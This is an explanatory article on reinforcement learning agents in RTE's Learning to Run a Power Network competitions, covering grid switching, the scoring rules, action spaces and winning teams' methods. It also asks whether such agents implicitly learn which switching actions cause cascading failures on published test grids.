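# Reinforcement learning agents in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions: what they learn about switching a grid, and about breaking it

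## How a grid is steered by switching, and how the contests score it

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions that RTE, the operator of the French high-voltage grid, held between 2019 and 2023. Entrants wrote programs, called agents, that had to keep a simulated electricity grid running for days or weeks at a time. An agent does this mainly by switching, which means disconnecting and reconnecting power lines, or rearranging the connections inside a substation, so that electricity takes other routes. Many of the leading agents learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards.

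The agents' data contain currents, voltages, generator outputs and demand, but nothing about cities, hospitals or the people who would lose power. Some lines in a grid can fail without consequence, while the failure of others would bring down a good part of the network. These weak points are also facts about electricity, so an agent could know nothing about human affairs and still have learned where a grid breaks. Did the L2RPN agents learn that while learning to keep a grid running? If they did, keeping a system ignorant of people is not enough to prevent it from learning how to harm them. All the evidence comes from published test grids, so any answer holds for those grids and not for a real network.

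### Lines, limits and cascades

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to loads, meaning anything that consumes it. Lines run between substations, where generators and loads connect to the grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for prospective entrants, lists three duties of a grid operator: to hold the voltage within a range, to match generation to demand at every moment, and to keep each line within its thermal limit. In L2RPN the simulator handles voltage and balance, and the agent has to keep the lines within their limits.

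A line has a thermal limit because current heats metal, and the heating grows with the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues say this caused the 2003 North American blackout. Line loading, written ρ, is a line's current divided by its thermal limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1, and if it stays overloaded for too long, protection equipment disconnects it.

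Disconnecting the line does not reduce demand, so the same power has to reach the same loads through fewer lines. The extra current may overload another line, whose disconnection may overload a third. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it is how a single fault becomes a blackout. Their standard defence is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single element. A line is critical if losing it would, in the grid's current state, overload other lines or black out part of the grid. The same line can therefore be critical at one hour and harmless at another. In 50 month-long scenarios that RTE prepared for the first contest, there were no overloads between two and five in the morning, but 3,230 on Wednesday evenings alone.

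Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so an operator cannot send it from a chosen generator to a chosen load. The operator can only change the paths or the amounts that go in. Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies for an overload by cost. The cheapest are switching a line in or out and splitting or rejoining a substation. Next is redispatching, in which the operator orders one generator to produce more and another to produce less. This costs money because it overrides the market's choice of the cheapest plants. Cutting off customers is the last resort.

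Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads attach to a busbar, a heavy conductor that joins them electrically. Most substations have at least two busbars. When every element is on the same one, the substation acts as a single junction. In bus splitting, the operator moves some elements to a second busbar and keeps the two apart, so the substation becomes two junctions and power can no longer pass directly between the two groups of elements. Bus splitting and line switching make up what the contests call topology actions, because both change how the grid is connected without changing generation or demand.

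Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that switching uses circuit breakers that grids already have, which can often operate tens of thousands of times. They also stress that a change in topology can shift flows across the whole network, whereas a change in one generator's output has mostly local effects. This reach gives a switching action its leverage, meaning how much it changes the loading of the lines that matter most. An action that can relieve a distant line can also overload one.

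### A grid small enough to do by hand

Take three substations, A, B and C, with a line between each pair. Every line has the same reactance, the property that mainly decides how alternating current divides among parallel routes. A generator at A produces 120 MW, another at B produces 60 MW, and a load at C consumes 180 MW. Power from A can reach C directly or by way of B, and the detour has twice the reactance, so two thirds take the direct line and one third goes round. The same split applies to power from B. If A produces *a* and B produces *b*, then in the usual linear approximation

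- line A–C carries (2*a* + *b*)/3,
- line B–C carries (*a* + 2*b*)/3,
- line A–B carries (*a* − *b*)/3.

That gives 100, 80 and 20 MW. Suppose A–C has a limit of 130 MW, B–C has a limit of 70 MW, and A–B has enough capacity for any flow in this example. Line B–C is then overloaded, at ρ = 80/70, or 1.14. If nobody acts, protection disconnects B–C and all 180 MW move to A–C. That raises A–C to ρ = 180/130, or 1.38, so it trips too and C loses power.

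An operator who may open one line has three candidates:

| Action | Flow on A–C (loading) | Flow on B–C (loading) | Flow on A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 MW (0.77) | 80 MW (1.14) | 20 MW |
| Open A–B | 120 MW (0.92) | 60 MW (0.86) | 0 |
| Open A–C | 0 | 180 MW (2.57) | 120 MW |
| Open B–C | 180 MW (1.38) | 0 | 60 MW |

Opening A–B cures the overload. It may seem odd that a grid copes better with a line fewer, but A–B was bringing 20 MW round to the weak line, and without it each generator feeds C through a line of its own. The cure has a price, because no alternative path remains. If A–C fails now, C loses 120 of its 180 MW on the spot. (The grid did not satisfy N-1 beforehand either, since neither line into C can carry 180 MW alone.)

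Opening A–C or B–C causes the blackout. Anyone who works through all three openings to find the one that helps therefore also learns which two cause the blackout, even without looking for them. This is why one might suspect that the L2RPN agents, in learning to keep a grid running, also learn how to break it.

Splitting substation A can have the same effect. Three elements meet there: the generator, one end of A–B and one end of A–C. Moving the end of A–B to its own busbar stops the flow on A–B, as opening the line would, but the line stays live and still affects voltages. Moving the end of A–C instead stops the flow on A–C in the same way. Moving the generator to its own busbar cuts it off from the grid. *Introduction*, a tutorial for entrants, warns that this ends the game in the contests.

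A split can also produce flows that no line switch can. Suppose the 120 MW at A came from two generators of 60 MW each, and the operator moved one of them to the second busbar together with the end of A–B. One generator would then feed C directly, and the other would send all its power through B. B–C would carry 120 MW, or 1.71 times its limit. The move is legal, and the substation diagram doesn't show that it would cause an overload. Redispatching is more predictable. By the formulas above, shifting 30 MW of production from B to A reduces the flow on B–C to exactly its 70 MW limit.

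### Learning by reward

On a grid of realistic size nobody can fill in the whole table by hand, so the contests test whether a program can learn which rows are worth trying. In reinforcement learning, the state is what the agent observes at a given moment, which here means the connections, the flows, and the amounts of power that each generator and load puts in or takes out. An action is anything the agent may do in response, including nothing. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers chose, and the grid moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward over time. The agent has to make mistakes to learn, and no operator would allow that on a real grid, so it needs a simulator.

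The action value, usually written Q, is the total reward to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …], starting from state *s* with action *a*.

Here E stands for the expected value, the *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that, in the three-substation example, the agent earns one point for every step the grid survives, with no discount, and never acts again after its first choice. An overloaded line trips after two steps, or at once if it carries more than twice its limit. Opening A–C is then worth roughly nothing, opening B–C about two points and doing nothing about four, while opening A–B earns a point for every step left in the day. An agent with accurate values for all four actions can rank them, and the three lowest values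 measure how quickly each mistake brings the grid down.

Not every agent holds such a list. Methods that learn action values estimate a number for each action and pick the highest, while others adjust the policy directly and output a probability for each action. Opening A–C would get a probability near zero, but so would a switch that merely does no good, so we can't tell from the probability alone whether an action is harmful or just useless. This matters in practice because the most common choice for grid control, proximal policy optimisation, is a method of the second kind. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of the field, found it in 11 of the 26 solutions compared.

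### Grid operation as a game

The 2019 contest used a platform called pypownet. From 2020 on, RTE used Grid2Op, an open-source framework that adds game rules to a power-flow simulator. An episode is a series of steps, each representing five minutes. At every step, the agent observes the state of the grid and chooses an action, then the simulator takes in new values for demand and generation and calculates the flows. In the main contest of 2020, an episode lasted a week, or 2,016 steps.

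The rules imitate the constraints of a control room. Under the defaults in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line trips after two steps above its limit, or immediately if the flow exceeds a second, higher threshold. It then stays out for at least ten steps. An agent may change one substation and one line per step. Contests can also impose a cooldown, a number of steps that the agent must wait before switching the same line or substation again.

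Cooldowns make errors hard to undo. In the first contest, a line tripped after two steps of overload, and the cooldown lasted three steps (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*). If an agent in the three-substation grid overloaded A–C by opening B–C, A–C would trip before the agent was allowed to close B–C again.

An episode ends early, in a "game over", when a load or generator loses its connection, when the grid splits into separate islands, or when the power flow equations have no solution. Losing one small load counts the same as losing everything, which makes the game stricter than real operation and rather crude for anyone studying failures.

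The feature that matters most for what agents know is the simulate function, which an agent can call before committing to an action to compute what it would do to the current state. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the 2020 contest, compares this to an operator checking a move before making it. The function does not reveal the future, so an agent cannot use it to learn which line will fail next. Grid2Op does not limit the number of calls by default, but the contests' limits on computing time did so in practice. Entrants had 20 minutes to finish their scenarios in 2019, ten times what the simplest agent needed, and 30 minutes in 2020. The ten best teams on each track in 2020 all used the function. An agent that calls it on a list of candidate actions fills in rows of the table, including bad ones, which it usually discards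 a moment later.

### What earns points

The first contest rewarded spare capacity. Each line's margin was 1 − ρ, or zero if the line was overloaded, and its score was 1 − (1 − margin)², which equals 1 − ρ² for a line within its limit. The same reduction in ρ therefore added more points on a heavily loaded line. Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.8 added 0.17 points, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 added only 0.05. An illegal action scored zero for that step, and a game over set the score for the entire scenario to zero.

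The 2020 contest replaced this with a measure based on the cost of running the grid, which the organisers rescaled for every scenario. An agent scored −100 if it blacked out the grid at the start, and 0 if it matched the do-nothing agent, a baseline that leaves the grid in its reference topology. It scored 80 for completing the scenario, and the last 20 points were for also cutting operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 hidden week-long scenarios, two for each month of the year, and an agent that overran its computing time received −100.

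In *Score Issue*, a post on the forum of a practice contest, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent that had survived a whole scenario scored zero. The reply was that the agent had done no better than doing nothing would have. For comparison, Marot and colleagues report in their retrospective that RTE's own expert system, built on hand-written rules, scored about 25 on one of the two tracks.

Neither scoring rule rewards an agent for identifying a weak point. An agent that avoids every dangerous state by habit scores as well as one that could also list them. Only contests in 2021 and 2023 also required agents to report when they expected to fail.

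### Seventy thousand switches

How much an agent can learn about a grid depends partly on how many things it can do to it. Van der Sar and colleagues count the single actions open to an agent on each test grid:

| Grid | Lines | Bus-splitting actions | Line-switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 20 | 150 or 178, by version | 19 |
| 36 substations | 59 | 66,810 | 58 |
| 118 substations (2020) | 186 | 72,107 | 178 |
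| 118 substations (2022) | 186 | 72,957 | 178 |

The number of actions jumps between the 14- and 36-substation grids because the number of ways to arrange a substation grows exponentially with its number of elements. With two busbars, *n* elements allow 2ⁿ arrangements. Half are duplicates, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing, and a few more would leave a generator, load or battery without a line. If *m* of the elements are generators, loads or batteries, 2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1) arrangements remain. Substation A in the small example has three, and a substation with three lines, a generator and a load has 13. With 17 elements, the first term is 65,536. Since the 36-substation grid is part of the 118-substation grid, and the other 82 substations add only about 5,300 actions, a few very large substations must account for most of the total.

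The list deliberately omits splits that would isolate a generator or load. It also omits opening any line whose loss would cut the grid in two, which engineers call a bridge. Each of the smaller grids has one bridge, and the largest has eight. Whoever prepares a list of sensible actions for an agent therefore has to find these crudest ways of breaking the grid first, which takes only a short formula. The agent doesn't discover these failures itself, so anything it has learned about where grids fail must concern actions that look harmless on paper but turn out badly at a particular load.

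Counting single actions also understates the problem, because actions add up over time. Marot and colleagues calculate that even the 14-substation grid in the 2019 contest has 2²⁰ combinations of open and closed lines and 2⁵⁶ ways of assigning elements to busbars.

The optimisation tools that engineers usually use cannot cope with numbers like these. An optimiser looks for the best setting of many variables under given constraints, and it does well when it can improve a solution by small steps. But a breaker is either open or closed, so two topologies cannot be blended into a third, and the flows respond to each switch in a nonlinear way. Van der Sar and colleagues classify the full problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the grid grows. Existing methods for bus splitting are slow, or allow splits at only a few substations, or replace the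 real equations with linear ones that ignore voltage, or treat one moment in isolation although each switch restricts the next. The 2019 organisers built a greedy agent that tried every single action at each step and took the best one, but it tended to get stuck in bad configurations. Human operators rely on experience.

### The contests, 2019 to 2023

L2RPN's *Competitions* gives the dates of most of the contests, and Grid2Op's *Available environments* describes the grids used from 2020 on. All but the two 2023 contests are named after academic conferences.

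- From May 2019, IJCNN: 14 substations, topology actions only, over six weeks.
- Spring 2020, WCCI: 36 substations, topology actions only, with lines out for planned maintenance.
- July to October 2020, NeurIPS: a robustness track on 36 substations, where an opponent cut heavily loaded lines, and an adaptability track on 118, where the share of renewable power varied. Both allowed redispatching.
- June to September 2021, ICAPS: 36 substations with an opponent, and alarms for the human operator.
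- June to August 2022, WCCI: 118 substations with an opponent, batteries and very little fossil fuel.
- 2023, TU Delft: a repeat of the 2022 contest.
- 2023, Paris Region: 118 substations, an opponent able to cut three lines at once, and alerts about individual lines.

### What "knowing where to cause failures" could mean

The phrase covers at least three different claims, and they call for different evidence.

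An agent's behaviour may show whether it has learned which lines are critical. If it protects a critical line more than others, or warns about the right line before it fails, its actions separate dangerous places from harmless ones. Behaviour is easy to observe, but it can be misread. Since 2020 most entrants have added a hand-written rule that reconnects any line as soon as the game permits. An agent with this rule restores every line as quickly as it can, so fast reconnection of a critical line doesn't show that the agent has learned the line is critical.

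It may also be possible to extract knowledge of harmful actions from a trained agent that never takes them. A good controller does not open A–C, so watching it will not reveal whether it represents that action as disastrous or merely as not worth taking. Its action values, if it has any, might reveal this. An analyst could rank actions from the lowest value up and check the ranking against a simulator. The lowest values may be inaccurate, though, because an agent tries bad actions less and less as training goes on, so its estimates of how bad they are get little correction.

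Someone may also be able to produce the knowledge with little work by using the agent, even if neither its behaviour nor its inner workings contain it. For instance, a program that looks for failures can test its attacks against an agent that defends the grid well. The agent is useful here only if it saves work, and simple failures take little work to find without it. Three power-flow calculations are enough for the three-substation grid. On the largest contest grid, testing the loss of each line in a given state takes 186, and any grid simulator can run them. Bad switching is also common, since Marot and colleagues found in 2019 that doing nothing worked much better than acting at random. The search takes more work when it covers combinations of failures and changes over time. The largest grid has 17,205 pairs of lines, the answer for each pair changes with the hour, and a competent defender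 will respond to whatever happens. If a trained agent makes failures noticeably easier to find, the saving should appear in these larger searches.

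## The 14-substation grid: agents that rely on a few switching actions

On the smallest contest grid, an analyst can check every substation an agent acts on. Agents needed only a few switching actions on this grid, both in the 2019 contest and in a 2026 experiment in which researchers copied a neural policy into a short set of rules. Whether these agents also learned where the grid fails depends on how they arrived at those actions, which depends partly on how the organisers built the grid.

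### A weak corridor, put there on purpose

About 100 people signed up for the 2019 contest, and 15 of them submitted entries regularly. The rules banned redispatching, so their agents could relieve an overloaded line only by rerouting power. This makes the contest a clean test of which switching actions have a large effect.

The grid has a transmission part in the south and a distribution part in the north, joined by a west and an east corridor. Marot and colleagues reasoned that if both corridors became overloaded at once, power would have no other route and no agent could win. They therefore tightened the limits on the west corridor and set the other lines' limits above the highest flow that occurs in the reference topology. With nobody acting, lines in the west corridor were then overloaded about 3% of the time. The organisers also tested a few topologies picked by experts, which together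 relieved 85% of the overloads. Some of the leverage that the agents later found was therefore there by design, because the organisers had chosen where the grid would be weak and had made sure that known switches would help.

*Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) describes what can happen on this grid when nobody acts. (Substation numbers here start at 0, as in Grid2Op.) The line between substations 1 and 4 overloads and trips, and the line between 4 and 5 trips two steps later. Both are in the tightened west corridor. One step after the second trip, two lines out of substation 8 trip at 312% and 174% of their limits, and part of the grid becomes an island.

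### Learning_RL: practice on a grid that does not collapse

The contest score was zero for every overloaded line, so an agent that learned directly from it would get no credit for reducing an overload it could not remove. Learning_RL, the team that came second, therefore wrote its own reward.

The team, Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues, used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor outputs a probability for each action. The critic estimates the future reward from the current state, and training shifts the actor's probabilities towards actions that turn out better than that estimate. In the team's first attempt, the agent received +1 for every step it survived and −1 for a game over. After 5,000 training episodes, it still could not keep the grid running for more than 50 steps.

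The team then dropped the duplicate substation arrangements, which halved the list from 312 to 156, and cut the agent's inputs from 438 numbers to 164. The new reward added up, over all lines,

R(ρ) = 0.95 − ρ if ρ ≤ 0.95, and α(0.95 − ρ) if ρ > 0.95,

and gave −100 for a game over. With α = 10, a line at ρ = 1.05 costs the agent one point and a line at 1.25 costs it three.

This helped, but the agent still took a long time to learn which actions were risky. A risky topology usually survived for fewer than five steps before the episode ended, so the agent saw little of what it was supposed to avoid. The team therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of training levels of increasing difficulty. At the first level, overloaded lines never tripped, but overloading them still lowered the reward. At the second, a line tripped only after 15 steps at more than twice its limit. The third level applied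 the normal rules. The agent trained this way finished 120 of 150 test weeks, while an agent trained under the normal rules from the start finished only a few.

The curriculum works because it lets the agent spend a long time in states that would normally end the episode. It taught an agent more about overloads than any other training method in the 2019 contest. But the critic gives one value for the whole state rather than one for each action. To find harmful switches with it, an analyst would have to simulate each switch and feed the resulting state to the critic, and the simulation would already have shown the overload.

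In the contest, Learning_RL's agent acted at only two substations, which Marot and colleagues call a bit restrictive. They suspect the team's reward function caused this. The agent was also the only entry that never called the simulate function, so its choices came entirely from what it had learned.

### Geirina: searching for good actions first

The winning team, Geirina, came from the research institute GEIRI North America. *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (Lan, Duan and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent built on a dueling deep Q-network. The network estimates the value of every action by adding how good the state is to how much better or worse than average the action is. These values might therefore reveal which switching actions are harmful.

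Pairing 156 substation actions with 20 line switches gave the team 3,120 possible actions, and training on all of them did not work. They used simulations and their knowledge of power systems to cut the list to 251: 155 substation actions, 19 line switches, the 76 most effective pairs of the two, and doing nothing. The team had therefore done much of the work of finding effective actions before reinforcement learning began.

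The team then trained the network by imitation, using 40,000 grid states from a simulator with a score for every action in each state. The network learned to predict these scores, and errors on the highest-scoring actions counted more than errors on the rest. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent simulated the ten actions with the highest values at each step and carried out the best one. Both stages improved the network's value estimates much more for good actions than for bad ones, so its lowest values are probably a poor guide to which actions break the grid.

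Lan and colleagues tested several versions of Geirina's agent on 200 unseen one-day scenarios. Doing nothing lost the grid in 91 of them. The agent trained only by imitation, which had learned to predict how well each action scores in a single snapshot, lost it in 198. After reinforcement learning, the agent lost it in 7. The team then added a rule that the agent would leave the grid alone until some line passed a loading threshold, and then simulate its best-ranked actions. With this rule it lost at most two scenarios, and none at four of the six thresholds tested. Much of the agent's success came from leaving the grid alone when no line was heavily loaded. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the agents built for later contests all had such a threshold.

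### Survival, and the distance from the best possible score

Both winners finished all ten hidden contest scenarios, which were one to three days long. Geirina's agent acted at more substations than Learning_RL's and gradually drifted away from the reference topology, while Learning_RL's moved back and forth between a few arrangements. Marot and colleagues suspected that the drift could do harm over longer periods, so they ran the agents on a larger batch of month-long scenarios. Geirina's agent failed on 5, Learning_RL's on 11, and an expert system that had failed one of the ten contest scenarios failed on 9. In one of the months, every agent failed. In Lan and colleagues' own tests on 200 scenarios of 18 days each, their agent failed on 12.

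The organisers also wanted to know how much spare capacity a perfect agent could have kept. No agent knows future demand, but the organisers did, and switching has no effect on demand or generation in this game. They could therefore compute what each topology would score at each moment without knowing how the grid had got there. They listed thirteen arrangements at five substations and added four lines to open or close, which gives 8,640 combinations if each substation may also stay as it is. They ran every combination through each scenario separately, then looked for the best route from one to the next. If r(τ, t) is the score of topology τ at time t, the best total from there on is

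best(τ, t) = r(τ, t) + max best(τ′, t + 1),

where the maximum runs over the topologies τ′ that the rules allow the agent to reach from τ in one step. The restriction matters because the highest-scoring topology of the evening may lie two switches away from the highest-scoring topology of the afternoon, and the best route then has to give up some points on the way.

This result beat every agent, but it is only nearly an upper bound because a topology outside the list might do better. The organisers scaled the scores so that this result was 100 and the do-nothing agent, run without game overs, was 0. On this scale, Geirina's agent scored between 47 and 93 on the ten scenarios, averaging 72. The expert system scored between −10.5 and 72.5 and beat Geirina's agent on two scenarios.

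The gap reflects both what Geirina's agent had not learned about the grid and what its designers had prevented it from trying. The computed route switched something every two or three steps on average, while Geirina's agent had a rule against acting when all lines were comfortably below their limits. A single game over was enough to lose the contest, so teams had good reason to give up spare capacity for safety.

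### The same two substations

Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) applied a much simpler method to the small grid in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*. They changed some of the line limits and allowed only bus splitting. They trained the agent on a single week, the one with the worst overload. In each round, the agent played that week 20 times, and its neural network learned to imitate the five best attempts. It managed 965 of 1,000 test weeks, compared with 297 for doing nothing. The test was lenient, because the agent's choices were partly random and a week counted as managed if any of at least 14 attempts succeeded.

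For each of the 965 weeks, Subramanian and colleagues listed the topologies that the best attempt went through. In 7 weeks the agent changed nothing, in 342 it made one change and in 601 it made two. Nearly all the changes were at substations 3 and 8, and only ten weeks also involved substation 1. The timing varied much more than the choice of action. When the only change was at substation 8, it sometimes came near the middle of the week and sometimes right at one end.

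An agent needs so few switching actions on this grid because it only has to relieve one bottleneck. Subramanian and colleagues had first run all 1,000 weeks in the reference topology, with line tripping turned off, and every overload occurred on the same line. Substations 3 and 8 are also the two ends of the east corridor, so rearranging either one changes how much power flows between the two halves of the grid. All three substations were already on the organisers' list for the 2019 upper bound.

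### A neural policy copied into a decision tree

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, asked how simple a controller for this grid could be. They trained a neural policy with proximal policy optimisation on a version of the grid with 219 possible actions. Then they distilled it into a simpler model, a decision tree trained to imitate its choices. They collected states in which at least one line was above ρ = 0.85 and sampled three actions from the policy's probabilities in each. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to one of up to 100 end points, called leaves, each of which names one action.

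The neural policy's choices were already very concentrated. It chose 149 of the 219 actions at least once in these states, but it chose one that rearranges substation 8 about 2,700 times and one that rearranges substation 3 about 1,540 times. These are counts of draws from the policy, not of switches carried out, so they show how likely the policy was to choose each action, not how much the action relieved the grid. The tree is even more concentrated. A single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and selects the substation 8 action, while most of the smaller leaves select the substation 3 action.

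Dmitruka and Freivalds then let each controller run the grid for 100 episodes of up to three weeks:

| Controller | Episodes finished | Average steps survived (of 6,048) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 1,584 |
| Neural policy | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |

The copy beat the original by a wide margin. Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest of 100 trees, with about 190,000 nodes in total, and it also finished 59 episodes. The extra detail did not improve the result, which suggests that there was little to extract from the policy beyond a few rules.

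The tree probably did better because the neural policy was only partly trained. At the start of training, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over all 219 actions. By the end, its choices were still about as random as a pick among four equally likely actions, so it made a fair number of poor ones by chance. The tree always picks the same action in the same state. Dmitruka and Freivalds report no run in which the neural policy always took its most probable action, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the randomness and how much from the tree itself. The policy's estimates of future reward were also weak, accounting for only about 15% of the variation in the reward it actually received.

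To see which inputs each controller relied on, the researchers scrambled one input at a time and measured the effect. The neural policy depended mainly on line loadings, especially that of one line. The tree depended mainly on busbar positions, and its first test checks which busbar a particular element is on. Of the tree's twenty most important inputs, fourteen described connections and two described line loadings.

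The tree learned only from states in which some line was already heavily loaded, so a high loading was little help in choosing an action. Elements change busbars in this game only when the agent moves them, so their positions record what the agent has already done. The tree can therefore work like a checklist, using the steps already taken to choose the next one. Loadings can serve just as well. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) got their steadiest training on the same grid from line loadings alone, although they also found that cutting the list of actions too far hurt performance.

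Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may do badly when a familiar topology occurs under unfamiliar electrical conditions. In one episode that the tree finished, it briefly pushed a line above ρ = 1.2. In another episode, all the controllers failed at about the same time. The study used only one small grid, and no opponent attacked its lines.

### What the remedies leave out

The agents on this grid learned a short list of remedies and when to apply them, which is much less than a map of the grid's weak points. The list shows roughly where the grid is under strain, because each remedy has to relieve something, but Subramanian and colleagues found their bottleneck by running the grid without an agent. In the 2019 contest, lines outside the west corridor could carry any flow that the reference topology produced. An agent would therefore see one of them overloaded only after it had switched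 something itself or another line had tripped, and this happened less often as the agent improved.

The switching actions that relieve overloads can even create weak points. In Subramanian and colleagues' study, the usual change at substation 8 puts only a load and one line on the second busbar. The load, which other lines could previously have supplied, then draws all its power through that line. If the line fails, the load loses power and the episode ends. The usual change at substation 3 does the same to another load. No opponent cut those lines, so the agent had little opportunity to learn this.

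## The 2020 winners: what they switched on a larger grid

The agents on the 14-substation grid had one bottleneck to relieve, which took only two or three switching actions. In 2020, RTE moved the contests to grids of 36 and 118 substations, where an agent can choose among roughly 70,000 topology actions. No entrant had the computing time to try them all at every step, so the winning teams needed ways to ignore most of them. This also limited what their agents could learn about breaking the grid, because they gained no experience of the actions that were left out.

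### KAIST: choosing a topology instead of an action

A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won the WCCI contest, which allowed only topology actions on the 36-substation grid. Hong reports in *1st Place at L2RPN Challenge 2020 WCCI* that the team's agent completed every test scenario and scored 75.72. Only 7 of the 50 teams scored above zero, which is the score for doing nothing.

*Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes an actor-critic agent that makes decisions on two levels. It does nothing until a line comes close to its limit. A neural network then proposes a goal topology, which assigns substation elements to busbars. The game lets the agent rearrange only one substation per step, so a hand-written rule decides the order. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai), Yoon's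 team tested four such rules, including one that starts with the substations whose lines are most heavily loaded.

A network that proposes a topology needs far fewer outputs than one that chooses among actions. A substation with 17 elements has about 65,000 possible arrangements, but 17 numbers, one per element, can describe any of them. KAIST's network was also a graph neural network, which passed information along the grid's connections, so its output for a substation depended on the neighbouring ones.

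The critic in this method estimates the value of the afterstate, the state just after the agent's move and before the simulator responds. Splitting one substation and then another gives the same topology as splitting them in the opposite order, so the agent has to learn the value of that topology only once.

Such a critic would be more convenient than Learning_RL's 2019 critic for finding harmful switches, because an analyst could give it a topology the agent had never chosen and read off the value without first calculating the flows. But the value would be reliable only for topologies similar to those the agent had visited, and there may have been few of these. Van der Sar and colleagues say the agent tends to settle on one effective configuration and keep it when conditions change. They say this is partly because the network's output must cross a threshold before it affects the action,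 so small adjustments during training often change nothing.

The agent switched lines using the automatic reconnection rule, not anything it had learned. KAIST introduced this rule, and most later entrants copied it.

### Shortening the list of actions

The NeurIPS contest followed in the summer, and most of its leading teams kept the more common design, in which a neural network chooses from a list of actions. They first had to shorten the list. Baidu's team, which won both tracks, used simple expert systems to cut it to 1,000 actions, or about 1.5% of those on the smaller grid. No team in the top ten kept more than that. The third-placed team in the WCCI contest had used 596.

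Huawei's team, which came second on the robustness track, used a program called the Teacher to shorten its list of actions. As van der Sar and colleagues describe it, the Teacher searched the whole list for the best single action whenever one was needed, and the team kept only the 208 actions that the Teacher had used. This search had to calculate the effects of bad actions as well as good ones, so the simulator produced information about harmful switches while the team was preparing its agent. The agent was trained on the shortened list, however, and had no chance to learn from the discarded actions.

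Short lists of a few hundred switching actions were enough to compete for the top places, even though the grid allows tens of thousands. The actions left out may still be useful, because a greedy search misses any action that helps only in combination with a later one.

### Baidu: a policy that proposes and a simulator that decides

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe Baidu's agent. Its policy is a plain neural network that gives each action on its list a probability. When the agent has to act, it

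1. takes the 100 most probable actions as candidates,
2. runs each through the simulate function and drops those that break the rules of the game,
3. carries out the candidate with the lowest risk, where the risk is the highest ρ on any line after the action.

In the three-substation grid, suppose the candidates were opening A–B, opening A–C and doing nothing. The simulator would give risks of 0.92, 2.57 and 1.14, and the agent would open A–B. Opening A–C would cause a blackout, but the simulator rejects it, so including it among the candidates does not worsen the policy's result. The result is poor only when all the candidates are poor. Training therefore does little to teach the policy which actions are disastrous, and a high probability does not mean the policy has learned that an action is safe.

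The simulation step also complicates training. The usual methods work out how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the reward, and they cannot trace this through a simulator that picks one candidate and discards the rest. Baidu's team used evolution strategies instead. They made *n* copies of the policy, added random noise to the parameters of each copy and let every copy run the grid. If θ stands for the parameters, εᵢ for the noise in copy *i* and rᵢ for the total reward that copy earned, the update is

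θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ rᵢεᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the noise and α the size of the step. The parameters move towards the changes that did well, and nobody needs to know why they did well. In the contest, the reward was simply how long the agent survived.

Evolutionary training takes a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each update, which took about an hour on 500 processors, and the agent needed about a hundred updates. (Marot and colleagues give a training time of 30 minutes on 500 cores, which would not be enough for one of these updates.) Baidu's agent and its closest rivals had been stuck at about 45 points on the robustness track. Baidu's team introduced evolutionary training ten days before the deadline and gained about ten points.

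Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. With only one, and so no choice to make by simulation, their agent did about as well as earlier reinforcement learning methods. Its score rose steadily as they allowed more. Part of this gain comes from searching more. To check whether training with more candidates also improved the policy itself, they tested policies trained with different numbers of candidates, giving each one 100. Those trained with more candidates still did better, so they had learned to propose better lists.

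Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with KAIST's. KAIST's method learned faster than two standard action-value methods but finished below them on the adaptability track. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the changing share of renewable power made future rewards harder to predict. They gave every method the same plain neural network, so the comparison apparently did not test KAIST's graph network. KAIST's own entry also did poorly in the NeurIPS contest, although Marot and colleagues note that the team was not very active in it.

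### The leaderboards, and how much learning added

These were the best scores on the two tracks:

| Place | Robustness track, 36 substations | Adaptability track, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu, 59.26 | Baidu, 51.06 |
| 2 | binbinchen (Huawei), 46.89 | kunjietang, 49.32 |
| 3 | lujixiang (State Grid of China), 44.62 | lujixiang, 49.26 |
| 4 | djmax008 (Geirina), 43.16 | djmax008, 42.70 |
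| 5 | tlEEmCES, 41.38 | TonyS, 28.02 |

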